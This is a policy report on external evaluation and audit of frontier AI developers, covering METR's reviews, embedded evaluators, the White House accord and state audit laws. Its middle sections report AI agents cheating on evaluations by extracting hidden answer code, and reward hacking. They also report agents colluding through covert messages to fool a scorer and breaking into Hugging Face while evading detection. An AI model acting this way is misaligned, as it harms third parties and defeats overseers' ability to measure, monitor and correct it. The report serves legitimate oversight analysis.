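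Anthropic received METR's list of objections on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. METR then prepared two versions of the review, one of the report as it stood and one that took account of the corrections it expected Anthropic to make. The main correction was to state that one respondent had never directly answered the question. Rewording the report could not fix the problems with the survey itself, so METR kept most of its criticisms. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but did not, and it redacted nothing.

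METR's point about partial automation soon looked important. In November it published the results of an 11-week study of Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, although people were still in charge. Anthropic's February argument had left out this kind of case.

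The study also drew on informal polls in which staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR had doubted this sort of self-report in its May review, and the figure probably deserves less weight for the same reason. The 1.9 estimate doesn't depend on the poll figure, but it does use Anthropic's own version of a capability index.

Outsiders cannot fully check METR's study because Anthropic redacted parts of it. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's statement that the redactions covered some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder to check, but he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show rivals how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic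 Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The concern about rivals is serious, because helping everyone speed up would add to the risk METR was studying.

### When the model cheats on the test

Tests of the models themselves have also become harder to interpret. In June METR (2026) evaluated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The time horizon is how long a software task takes a skilled person when the model succeeds at such tasks half the time. METR estimates it by giving the model tasks of different lengths.

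GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. By cheating, METR means exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
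|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

None of these choices is satisfactory. The first assumes that a model that cheated could not have solved the task honestly. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out, it also puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The last counts stealing the answer as the skill being measured. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work.

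METR did not treat any of the figures from the independent test as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it had to rely partly on the long-term trend and partly on OpenAI's own results from other benchmarks.

METR found the model's bad behaviour reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it, which suggested that the company would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. This makes it hard to write a standard. An honest model would meet a 2% limit on cheating, for instance, but so would a model that was better at hiding what it did.

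Models also respond to who seems to be asking. Krywko describes an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but changed the apparent identity of the user. The effects were small on average, but models tended to be more cautious with people who seemed to work for AI companies. Evaluators working inside a developer may therefore have to make sure that the model does not mistake them for the developer's staff.

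### The attack on Hugging Face

Twelve days after METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model was involved in the most serious known incident of this kind. On 8 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well they can break into software. OpenAI had accidentally made some of the tasks impossible. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but some found a way to exchange messages and worked together to fool the test's automated scorer. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

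*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined an attack. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

The model that contributed most to the incident was a research prototype that the company never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Tests tied to product launches would therefore have missed that model. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI's training may have accidentally encouraged the behaviour. In some training runs, models had received rewards after exploiting faults in their environment.

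The incident also makes OpenAI's monitoring less reassuring than METR found it in June. According to The Indian Express's *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the agents had been breaking into systems for two months without anyone realising what they were doing. METR's spring forecast that agents inside the companies could soon do more without permission held up better. The July agents did so, though OpenAI's staff had launched them.

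Anthropic and Meta reported smaller incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* also mentions an AI intrusion into an Australian government website. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that METR had already documented dozens of cases in which agents at the major companies ignored people's intentions. Most of those cases did not involve a break-in at another company.

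#### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI invited two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to investigate. They took no payment and could study the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices. OpenAI first gave them two days, starting on 29 July, then asked them back twice, for a total of six days. Cotra told The Indian Express that the team's view changed greatly over the six days, and that it did not learn until the last day about the complex way the agents had organised themselves. With only the original two days, the team would probably have published a less accurate account.

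OpenAI shared more than 1,000 complete transcripts, and its staff answered questions. The company could redact any unpublished information except the investigation's general scope and terms. The investigators said there were no important unexplained redactions. They also made some changes to emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI.

The investigators focused on the week from 7 to 13 July. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training, how the agents later broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's plans to prevent a repeat. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thought the break-in at OpenAI probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was. OpenAI's own report covered the whole period, but in less depth. It was 37 pages long, and the investigators' report was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked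 Hugging Face* (2026).

The three investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not check its claims. OpenAI had advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validate its findings. ISO/IEC would class that as a first-party check if the advisers worked under OpenAI's control.

The investigators had to give much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They did not notice it lying to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied. Wijk said the main problem was that the AI analysts were often swayed by the reasoning of the agents they were studying. An investigator could reduce this risk by using a model from another developer, but the transcripts contain secrets that OpenAI might not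 want to send to a rival.

OpenAI said the collaboration set an important precedent and that it would use what it learned to support future investigations. METR has proposed that companies log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, in which investigators would try to establish what the agents did and why.

Public authorities have since begun their own investigations. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August. In November California sued the company, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". No court has yet ruled on that claim. State lawyers have much less technical knowledge than METR, but OpenAI cannot limit their investigations to a single week.

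### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both now have agreements with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer and are meant to have access like an employee's. Amodei committed Anthropic to this on 12 September, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes a three-tier arrangement that Anthropic announced on 15 October. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report on these terms. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Only METR is in the top tier, which adds employee-level access.

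OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research's terms are the most detailed, and thezvi quotes them at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares them with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four agreed claims about whether models covertly work against OpenAI |
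| Access | Computers, offices and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Material outside the agreed claims, and whatever OpenAI withholds on security, technical or intellectual property grounds |
| Talking to staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, except in the categories above | Approved staff only, unless OpenAI is brought in first |
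| Publication | No veto by Anthropic | Two reports, with restrictions on using what staff say |
| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance; METR may criticise them publicly | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions; Apollo may explain the effect |

Suppose an employee tells Apollo over lunch that OpenAI skipped a test. Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some control over the use of informal remarks, the kind of evidence that most helps an investigator who does not yet know where to look.

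The other three agreements are also narrow. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR had asked for a broader survey that included internal incidents such as the one involving Hugging Face. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models used only inside the company. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so its work may be valuable but is closer to consulting than to an outside check.

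None of the four is meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as thezvi points out, so this report counts them as evaluations rather than audits. OpenAI presents them as part of its commitments under the White House accord.

The gap between these terms and Altman's promise drew criticism. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, noted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. It also said assessors could ask to speak to other employees.

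OpenAI has somewhat relaxed its control over what outside assessors publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the earlier terms, under which the company reviewed and approved assessors' publications. Apollo's later terms do not allow OpenAI to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

Anthropic's terms are better on access and publication, but they leave Anthropic in charge of the arrangement. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the company compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic concedes the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank examiner works for a public authority and does not need the bank's invitation.

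Evaluators may also grow too close to the people they work beside. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the setup was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo made the same point about Friday drinks with the staff. Rotating the evaluators would help, but newcomers need time to learn how a company works. The Hugging Face investigators were still learning basic facts on their sixth day.

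### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators rely on employees to tell them what to ask about, so many of the people involved were worried when OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gave both sides' accounts of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

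OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three people it dismissed broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was done, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety.

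All three had been closely involved with the Hugging Face investigation, according to thezvi. Balesni says that in the week of the dismissals, a month after Altman's public promise, outside auditors were still negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access.

The two accounts are partly compatible. The researchers could have broken a confidentiality rule while trying to help an investigator whom OpenAI had invited. Outsiders cannot judge whether dismissing the researchers was reasonable without knowing what they shared.

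Whoever is right, employees now have reason to be careful about what they say to evaluators. Under the two companies' later terms, Anthropic lists what staff may not share with METR and lets them discuss the rest, while OpenAI approves individual employees for contact with Apollo. Anthropic's rule gives a worried employee more freedom to approach an evaluator without first telling the company.

### The evaluators' money and their own rules

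METR has a small staff, but its *Updates* records around $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. The money comes from donations, and METR accepts no payment for its assessments, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It does accept free access to models and free use of them. Refusing fees removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on the companies for access, however much it raises in donations. OpenAI's 2025 policy was to offer payment to all its outside assessors, although some declined. The company said that payment never depended on the results.

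Evaluators also have to protect what they learn. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models in March, and that attackers had later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But an organisation that holds secrets from several rival developers is an attractive target, and developers can cite this when they refuse access. Anthropic withholds its model architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. Inside METR, even researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

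Evaluators have started to write rules for themselves. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, already covers disclosure of the limits on an evaluation. The day before Anthropic's October announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that redactions and limits on access be made public. Apollo's terms with OpenAI allow it to disclose such limits but fall well short of METR's proposal on private interviews.

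METR has also proposed that an assessment of loss-of-control risk cover a developer's internal incidents, whether training might be hiding evidence of worse behaviour, whether the company's agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR tentatively plans another assessment like the four-company one in late 2026, with clearer standards for what companies disclose. Ending companies' right to leave without notice would be a good start, because a company that expects an unfavourable report has the most reason to use that right.

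## The White House accord and the first American audit laws

The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI work on terms that each company agreed to individually. In the second half of 2026, American politicians tried to make outside checks a more general obligation. Illinois enacted a law in July that requires annual audits from 2028, and California enacted two laws about auditors in September. Then, on 29 September, President Trump and executives of six companies signed a voluntary accord with earlier deadlines than the state laws.

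### The four layers of the accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence takes its name from the term that Trump has told federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the text. Each company promises four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. The areas named are cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats, and models that hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
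2. An internal team, which checks that the controls work and that problems get fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors.

The external auditor checks the company's controls, not its models. Suppose a company uses software that reads its agents' commands and raises an alarm when an agent tries to break into another system. The auditor could plant some break-in attempts and count how many the software catches. The accord does not require the auditor to measure how good the agents are at breaking in, or to judge whether the company should be running them at all.

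The words "or evaluator" also leave companies some latitude. OpenAI, for instance, counts its four narrow agreements with outside evaluators towards its commitments.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord, but Microsoft and Amazon did not. Some lists of the signatories include xAI instead of SpaceX, but the two are now the same business. Tesla Mag's *Accord sur la superintelligence* (2026) reports that Elon Musk signed for "XAI", whose purchase SpaceX had announced in February. The White House now lists SpaceX.

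### No force of law

Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves, Infosecurity Magazine reported. The accord creates no legal requirement, sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of supervising the companies, according to an analysis in the National Law Review.

The administration has not ruled out going further. The signatories say it may eventually make sense to write the four layers into law. On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report is due around 1 February 2027.

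Scott Kupor, one of its vice chairs, has suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify and enforce compliance. He said "we're not just going to sit around" waiting for the companies' own word, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The accord gives officials no such role, so they would have to rely on existing law or ask Congress for new powers.

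### The December deadlines

The accord originally set no dates, but the White House published some after the task force met the six companies on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House statement. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put technical controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

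The order of these steps is odd, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has settled the standards for the controls that the auditor will assess. The board committee may then meet on the day the standards are due. Even the light audit that Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 takes at least a few weeks, so a committee that meets in January can mostly just confirm that the company has a team, an auditor and a plan. Anthropic and OpenAI may have more to show because their outside evaluators started earlier.

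The new dates also leave the main gaps in the accord open:

- The standard. Each company writes its own minimum. The six have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, but have set no date for finishing them.
- The auditor's qualifications. The accord does not define independence or competence, and no public body approves the auditor.
- Publication. The auditor reports to the board committee. The signatories say that the four layers will give the public confidence in the technology, as IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports, but they have not promised to publish what the auditor finds.
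- Completion. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, notes that no deadline applies to the audit itself.

A company could therefore meet every deadline by hiring a consultancy with no experience of AI, adopting two pages of internal standards and receiving a confidential report in 2029. The six signatories may well do much better than this, but outsiders would have trouble telling if one did not, because a company could truthfully say it had hired an external auditor whether the audit was a two-week review of documents or a year of hard testing.

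### Illinois: who must have an audit

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first American law to require audits of frontier AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), much of the act follows two earlier laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Those laws require developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, but neither requires an outside audit. Under SB 53, a developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors but does not have to use any.

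The Illinois audit duty applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The operation count includes later stages of training as well as the first run. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the developer with 100,000 chips in the earlier example would pass the computing threshold in about 29 days.

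The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies covered. Google and Meta easily pass the revenue test. Microsoft and Amazon would be covered if they trained a large enough model, whether or not they signed the accord. A well-funded start-up with little revenue would be exempt from the audit, however capable its model, but would still have to report incidents and publish basic facts about each new model.

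### What the Illinois auditor examines

From 1 January 2028, a covered developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework on catastrophic risk. The framework must describe, among other things, which dangerous capabilities the company tests for, what it does when it finds them, how it protects its unreleased model weights, and how it handles the risks of using models internally. The auditor checks every year whether the developer has complied with this part of the law, including whether it followed its own framework, published the required report with each new model, and avoided materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

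The Illinois audit covers a company's public claims as well as its controls, which makes it broader than the accord's in one way. But the law sets no minimum level of safety. A developer could write that it will add safeguards only once a model can design a biological weapon without any human help. The auditor might think this far too late but would still have to report that the developer had complied. The law also asks the auditor for recommendations, but only on how to improve compliance, not on the safety thresholds.

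The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the audit further. The term means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The definition would not cover self-harm encouraged by a chatbot.

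The annual audit does not directly cover the duty to report incidents to the state, because that duty is in a different part of the law. The duty also has gaps. A developer must report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if the theft leads to death or injury or the incident qualifies on other grounds. If a model deceives the developer to get around its controls, the developer must report this only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face may not have met these conditions.

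### Access, independence and publication in Illinois

The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The law does not mention staff interviews or tests of the models. An auditor could argue that both are necessary, or note their absence in the report's methods section. METR has a clearer right to talk to Anthropic's employees under its voluntary agreement than an auditor has under the Illinois law.

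Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The audit firm needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The developer chooses the firm, and no public body licenses it. The law does not expressly stop the firm from selling the developer other services, or require the developer to change firms every few years.

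The audit must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards, but nobody has yet written an equivalent for frontier AI. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes NIST's voluntary 2023 framework as the only generally recognised one for managing AI risk. The framework offers guidance but does not specify tests that a model must pass. The law's drafters may have expected standards to appear by 2028. If none do, each audit firm will have to decide what is generally accepted.

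The publication rules are much stronger than the accord's. The auditor must sign a report that states whether the developer has substantially complied, describes and explains any material deviation, assesses the company's internal controls, and discloses the methods, the people involved and their conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a copy and a summary. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, but must explain the redactions as far as it safely can.

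The copy that goes to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general is also redacted, and the developer may redact the report even when either office asks for access to it. The officials who enforce the law therefore may not see the evidence behind an auditor's conclusion unless they obtain it another way, such as through a lawsuit.

Only the attorney general can sue. The maximum penalty for skipping the audit or breaking the company's own framework is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost roughly the same amount, so a cynical developer might save little or nothing by paying for a thorough one. Bad publicity and the prospect of repeated penalties would probably matter more to a large company than the first fine.

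### California: rules for auditors first

California has so far regulated auditors without requiring any developer to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both laws on 9 September 2026.

The first, SB 813, creates a category of approved assessors called independent verification organisations. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for them by 1 January 2028. It must consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks, employs enough experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is not controlled by the company it assesses. The agency must also set procedures for suspending or removing an organisation for reasons such as misleading statements in its reports or lapses in its own cybersecurity. Working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies will help identify standards.

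An approved organisation may charge the company it assesses a market rate if the fee does not depend on the result. Each year it must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding. The law does not require it to report what it found at any company.

SB 813 expressly allows developers not to hire an auditor. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, a court may consider the developer's audit if it met one of these standards, but the audit does not decide the case. This sensibly addresses the worry that companies will buy shallow audits as legal protection, because a court can give more weight to a long investigation than to three weeks of testing.

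The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which carries the official digest, describes rules on independence and a channel for reporting misconduct. The agency can investigate and remove an auditor who breaks the rules. Registration mainly requires an auditor to supply information and pay a fee, so it is weaker evidence of competence than approval under SB 813.

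Legislators also softened AB 1405 before passing it. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit. This rule allows an auditor to join the company soon after the audit ends, although the law also has a general ban on relationships that would impair an auditor's independence.

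Newsom soon decided the timetable was too slow. On 18 September he ordered the agency to publish the SB 813 criteria by 1 May 2027 and to finish key work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). The criteria would then be available before the first Illinois audits, and developers there could hire firms that meet them, although Illinois law does not require it.

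Virginia's HB 797, enacted this year, directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study how a state agency could license independent auditors and to recommend legislation. The Transparency Coalition, which has advised legislators on audit bills in Illinois and California, expects Virginia to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

### What California's experts advised

In his order, Newsom also asked a group of four experts whether the state should go further. According to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*, the options put to them included placing auditors inside frontier AI companies and redefining reportable incidents to include events like the Hugging Face attack. The experts were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson of the Institute for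 Advanced Study; and Rob Reich of Stanford.

Newsom released their recommendations on 18 November. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that the group wants the state to set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. This would fill the largest gap in the Illinois law, which lets developers choose their own safety thresholds. The group also advised giving the state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap the use of AI to build more capable AI.

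Under other recommendations described in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, California would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or expertise. It would also consider having officials assign auditors to companies. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that they can keep working with them. Assigning auditors would remove much of that pressure, though a company's staff might give an assigned auditor less help than one the company had invited.

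The group proposes a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, to fund a public computing programme. This could work against its other recommendations, because a company would pay more tax for a thorough audit than for a cheap one. A levy on revenue or computing power would raise the money without penalising thorough audits.

None of this is law yet. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Newsom is about to leave office. The recommendations may still have some influence on his successor and on other states. In September, before the accord and the expert group's report, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

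### Proposals in Washington

A federal law could replace this patchwork with one set of duties. The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would set federal testing requirements. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supports the bill and that Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called for a committee vote on it in September.

Obernolte had already released a draft of a different bill, the Great American AI Act, with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In the same week in June, OpenAI proposed what it called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). A company that operates in every state has reason to prefer one set of rules to fifty. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the laws of California,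 New York and Illinois are already similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice. That is fair for safety frameworks and incident reports, but only Illinois requires an audit.

The Illinois legislation allows the state to let developers comply with federal rules or guidance instead of its own requirements, if the federal ones impose equivalent duties, including independent audits. The accord would not qualify, because it has no rules on reporting incidents and is not a federal law, regulation or guidance document. A federal law that omitted audits would not qualify either, though Congress could override the state laws.

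Dario Amodei set out a more demanding plan in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would make risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators compulsory for frontier developers, and would let the government block risky training. Amodei does not want a general pause, but under his plan a developer whose new model was much stronger than its last would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

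The wait in Amodei's plan would give outsiders time to find a problem before the model started to shape its successor. An Illinois auditor reports once a year, possibly long after the company has started using a model, and an auditor under the accord has no deadline. Sixty to ninety days is short but can be enough for useful work. METR's study of how AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took 77 days. Evaluators who already worked inside the company could probably do more in that time than newcomers.

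The hard part would be deciding when a model is "much stronger". For example, METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR scored the model's cheating. If the rule relied on such a measure, a scoring choice could determine whether a company had to wait three months.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The phrase usually means that an industry has shaped regulation to its own advantage, for instance by supporting rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic is among the companies that could comply most easily, and a mandatory wait could help whichever company was ahead when it began. But the wait and the power to block training would most restrict the developers with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and a revenue threshold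 like the one in Illinois would protect most small companies. The charge also applies to the accord that Trump signed, under which six large companies will meet to write their own industry's standards.

### One developer under both sets of rules

The table lists, in order, the main duties of a hypothetical developer that signed the accord, earns $5 billion a year and has trained several models above the Illinois threshold. The Illinois law sets no later start date for the duties shown as starting in 2027, so they appear to begin when the law takes effect.

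| When | What the developer must do | Who receives or sees it | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal checking team, hire an external auditor, announce a plan for technical controls | The public sees the plan | Accord |
| 1 January 2027 | File a statement of its names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and pay a fee | State agency | Illinois |
| From 1 January 2027 | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | State agency and attorney general | Illinois |
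| From 1 January 2027 | Publish a report with each new model | The public | Illinois |
| From 1 January 2027 | Summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | State agency | Illinois |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards; aim to hold a board committee meeting | Board committee | Accord |
| 1 January 2028 | Publish and follow a safety framework; start hiring an auditor each year | The public sees the framework | Illinois |
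| Within 30 days of receiving the audit report | Publish a summary and the redacted report | The public, state agency and attorney general | Illinois |

Suppose that in March 2027 the auditor hired under the accord discovers that engineers had been using a powerful new model across the company for three weeks before anyone carried out the promised safety review. The auditor tells the board committee, which should make sure it doesn't happen again. The company need not tell anyone else. But if the company had assured the public that it always finished such reviews before using a new model, Illinois could already seek a penalty for a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The state law could therefore give some legal force to companies' statements about their voluntary commitments.

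If the same thing happened in 2028 and the company's framework promised a review, skipping it would itself break the law. The Illinois auditor would describe the lapse as a material deviation and record the company's explanation. The attorney general could then seek up to $1 million for a first violation. If the auditor started in March and delivered the report on 1 September, the public would have a redacted version by 1 October 2028, 21 months after the accord's deadline for hiring an auditor. The wait could be longer because Illinois does not set a date for finishing the first audit.

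The developer could use the same firm for both audits if the firm met the Illinois rules on independence, but the firm would have to check two different things. Under the accord, the auditor checks whether the controls work. Under Illinois law, the auditor mainly checks whether the developer did what the law and its own framework required. A developer that ran its monitoring software exactly as promised but still missed half of the break-in attempts would comply with Illinois law, at least on that point, and do badly under the accord. A single report covering both would be more useful than a report on either alone, and the Illinois requirement would make most of it public.

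### Voluntary audits or legal duties

The best argument for a voluntary approach is speed. The companies signed the accord in September and are due to hire auditors by the end of December, while Illinois will not require an audit until 2028. Voluntary terms are also easier to change, which matters when nobody is sure what a good audit involves. The National Law Review analysis adds that a general requirement for effective controls and independent testing may stay useful longer than detailed rules on how to build a model. But legislators can also write flexible requirements into law, so this point does not favor voluntary terms.

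Requiring audits by law can also harm the relationship between auditor and company. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations assessed only because the law requires it tend to do the minimum, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. METR's experience is some evidence for this, since Anthropic has given it more access than any American law requires. If a law had already set the required access, Anthropic's lawyers might have treated it as the limit.

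However, a company can withdraw from a voluntary audit when it matters most. The accord does not bind companies that did not sign it, and it relies on the goodwill of rivals who lose money when they delay a release. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, worries that companies will test for show to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. The Illinois law probably isn't strong enough by itself, because a developer can choose a friendly auditor and write an undemanding framework. But it requires the auditor to sign a report that other experts can read and criticise.

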